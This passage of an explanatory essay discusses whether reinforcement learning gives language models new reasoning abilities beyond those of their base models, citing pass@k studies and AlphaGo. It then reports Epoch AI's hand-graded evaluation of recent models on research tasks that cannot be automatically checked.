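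Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, and the base models did better when it was large. The base models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Models did gain new patterns of reasoning from distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. DeepMind had seen something similar in 2016, when the policy AlphaGo learned by imitating humans guided its search better than the stronger policy it learned from self-play.

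Later work disputes this conclusion. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks and found that it solved some problems its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning, since a base model can sometimes guess correctly when given hundreds of attempts. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also contradicts the earlier paper's conclusion.

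Treating everything a model could produce as something it can already do has a more basic problem. AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. A random player has a tiny chance of playing any game, including a perfect one, so with enough attempts it would match every later version. Yet self-play clearly improved the program. If a base model needs a billion attempts to find a proof and the trained model needs ten, training has made as large a practical difference as any new ability would.

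The comparison by Yue and colleagues also predates the models that solved open problems in 2026. To extend the comparison to those models, someone would have to give each one's base model many attempts at the same problems and check the proofs.

### Research that nobody can check exactly

The models do less well when no program can check their work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

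In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. This is nearly the opposite of the patience Bloom saw in the unit-distance result. The type of task is not the only difference, since Epoch used publicly available models while unreleased ones produced many of the mathematical results. One organisation's tasks are also a small sample of research.

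But the difference fits what we know about how these systems learn. When a proof fails a check, the model gets a clear signal to try something else, and developers can reward it for eventually succeeding. A weak research report doesn't fail as obviously. Epoch found that the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model with that bias could write a hundred reports and still choose the wrong one.
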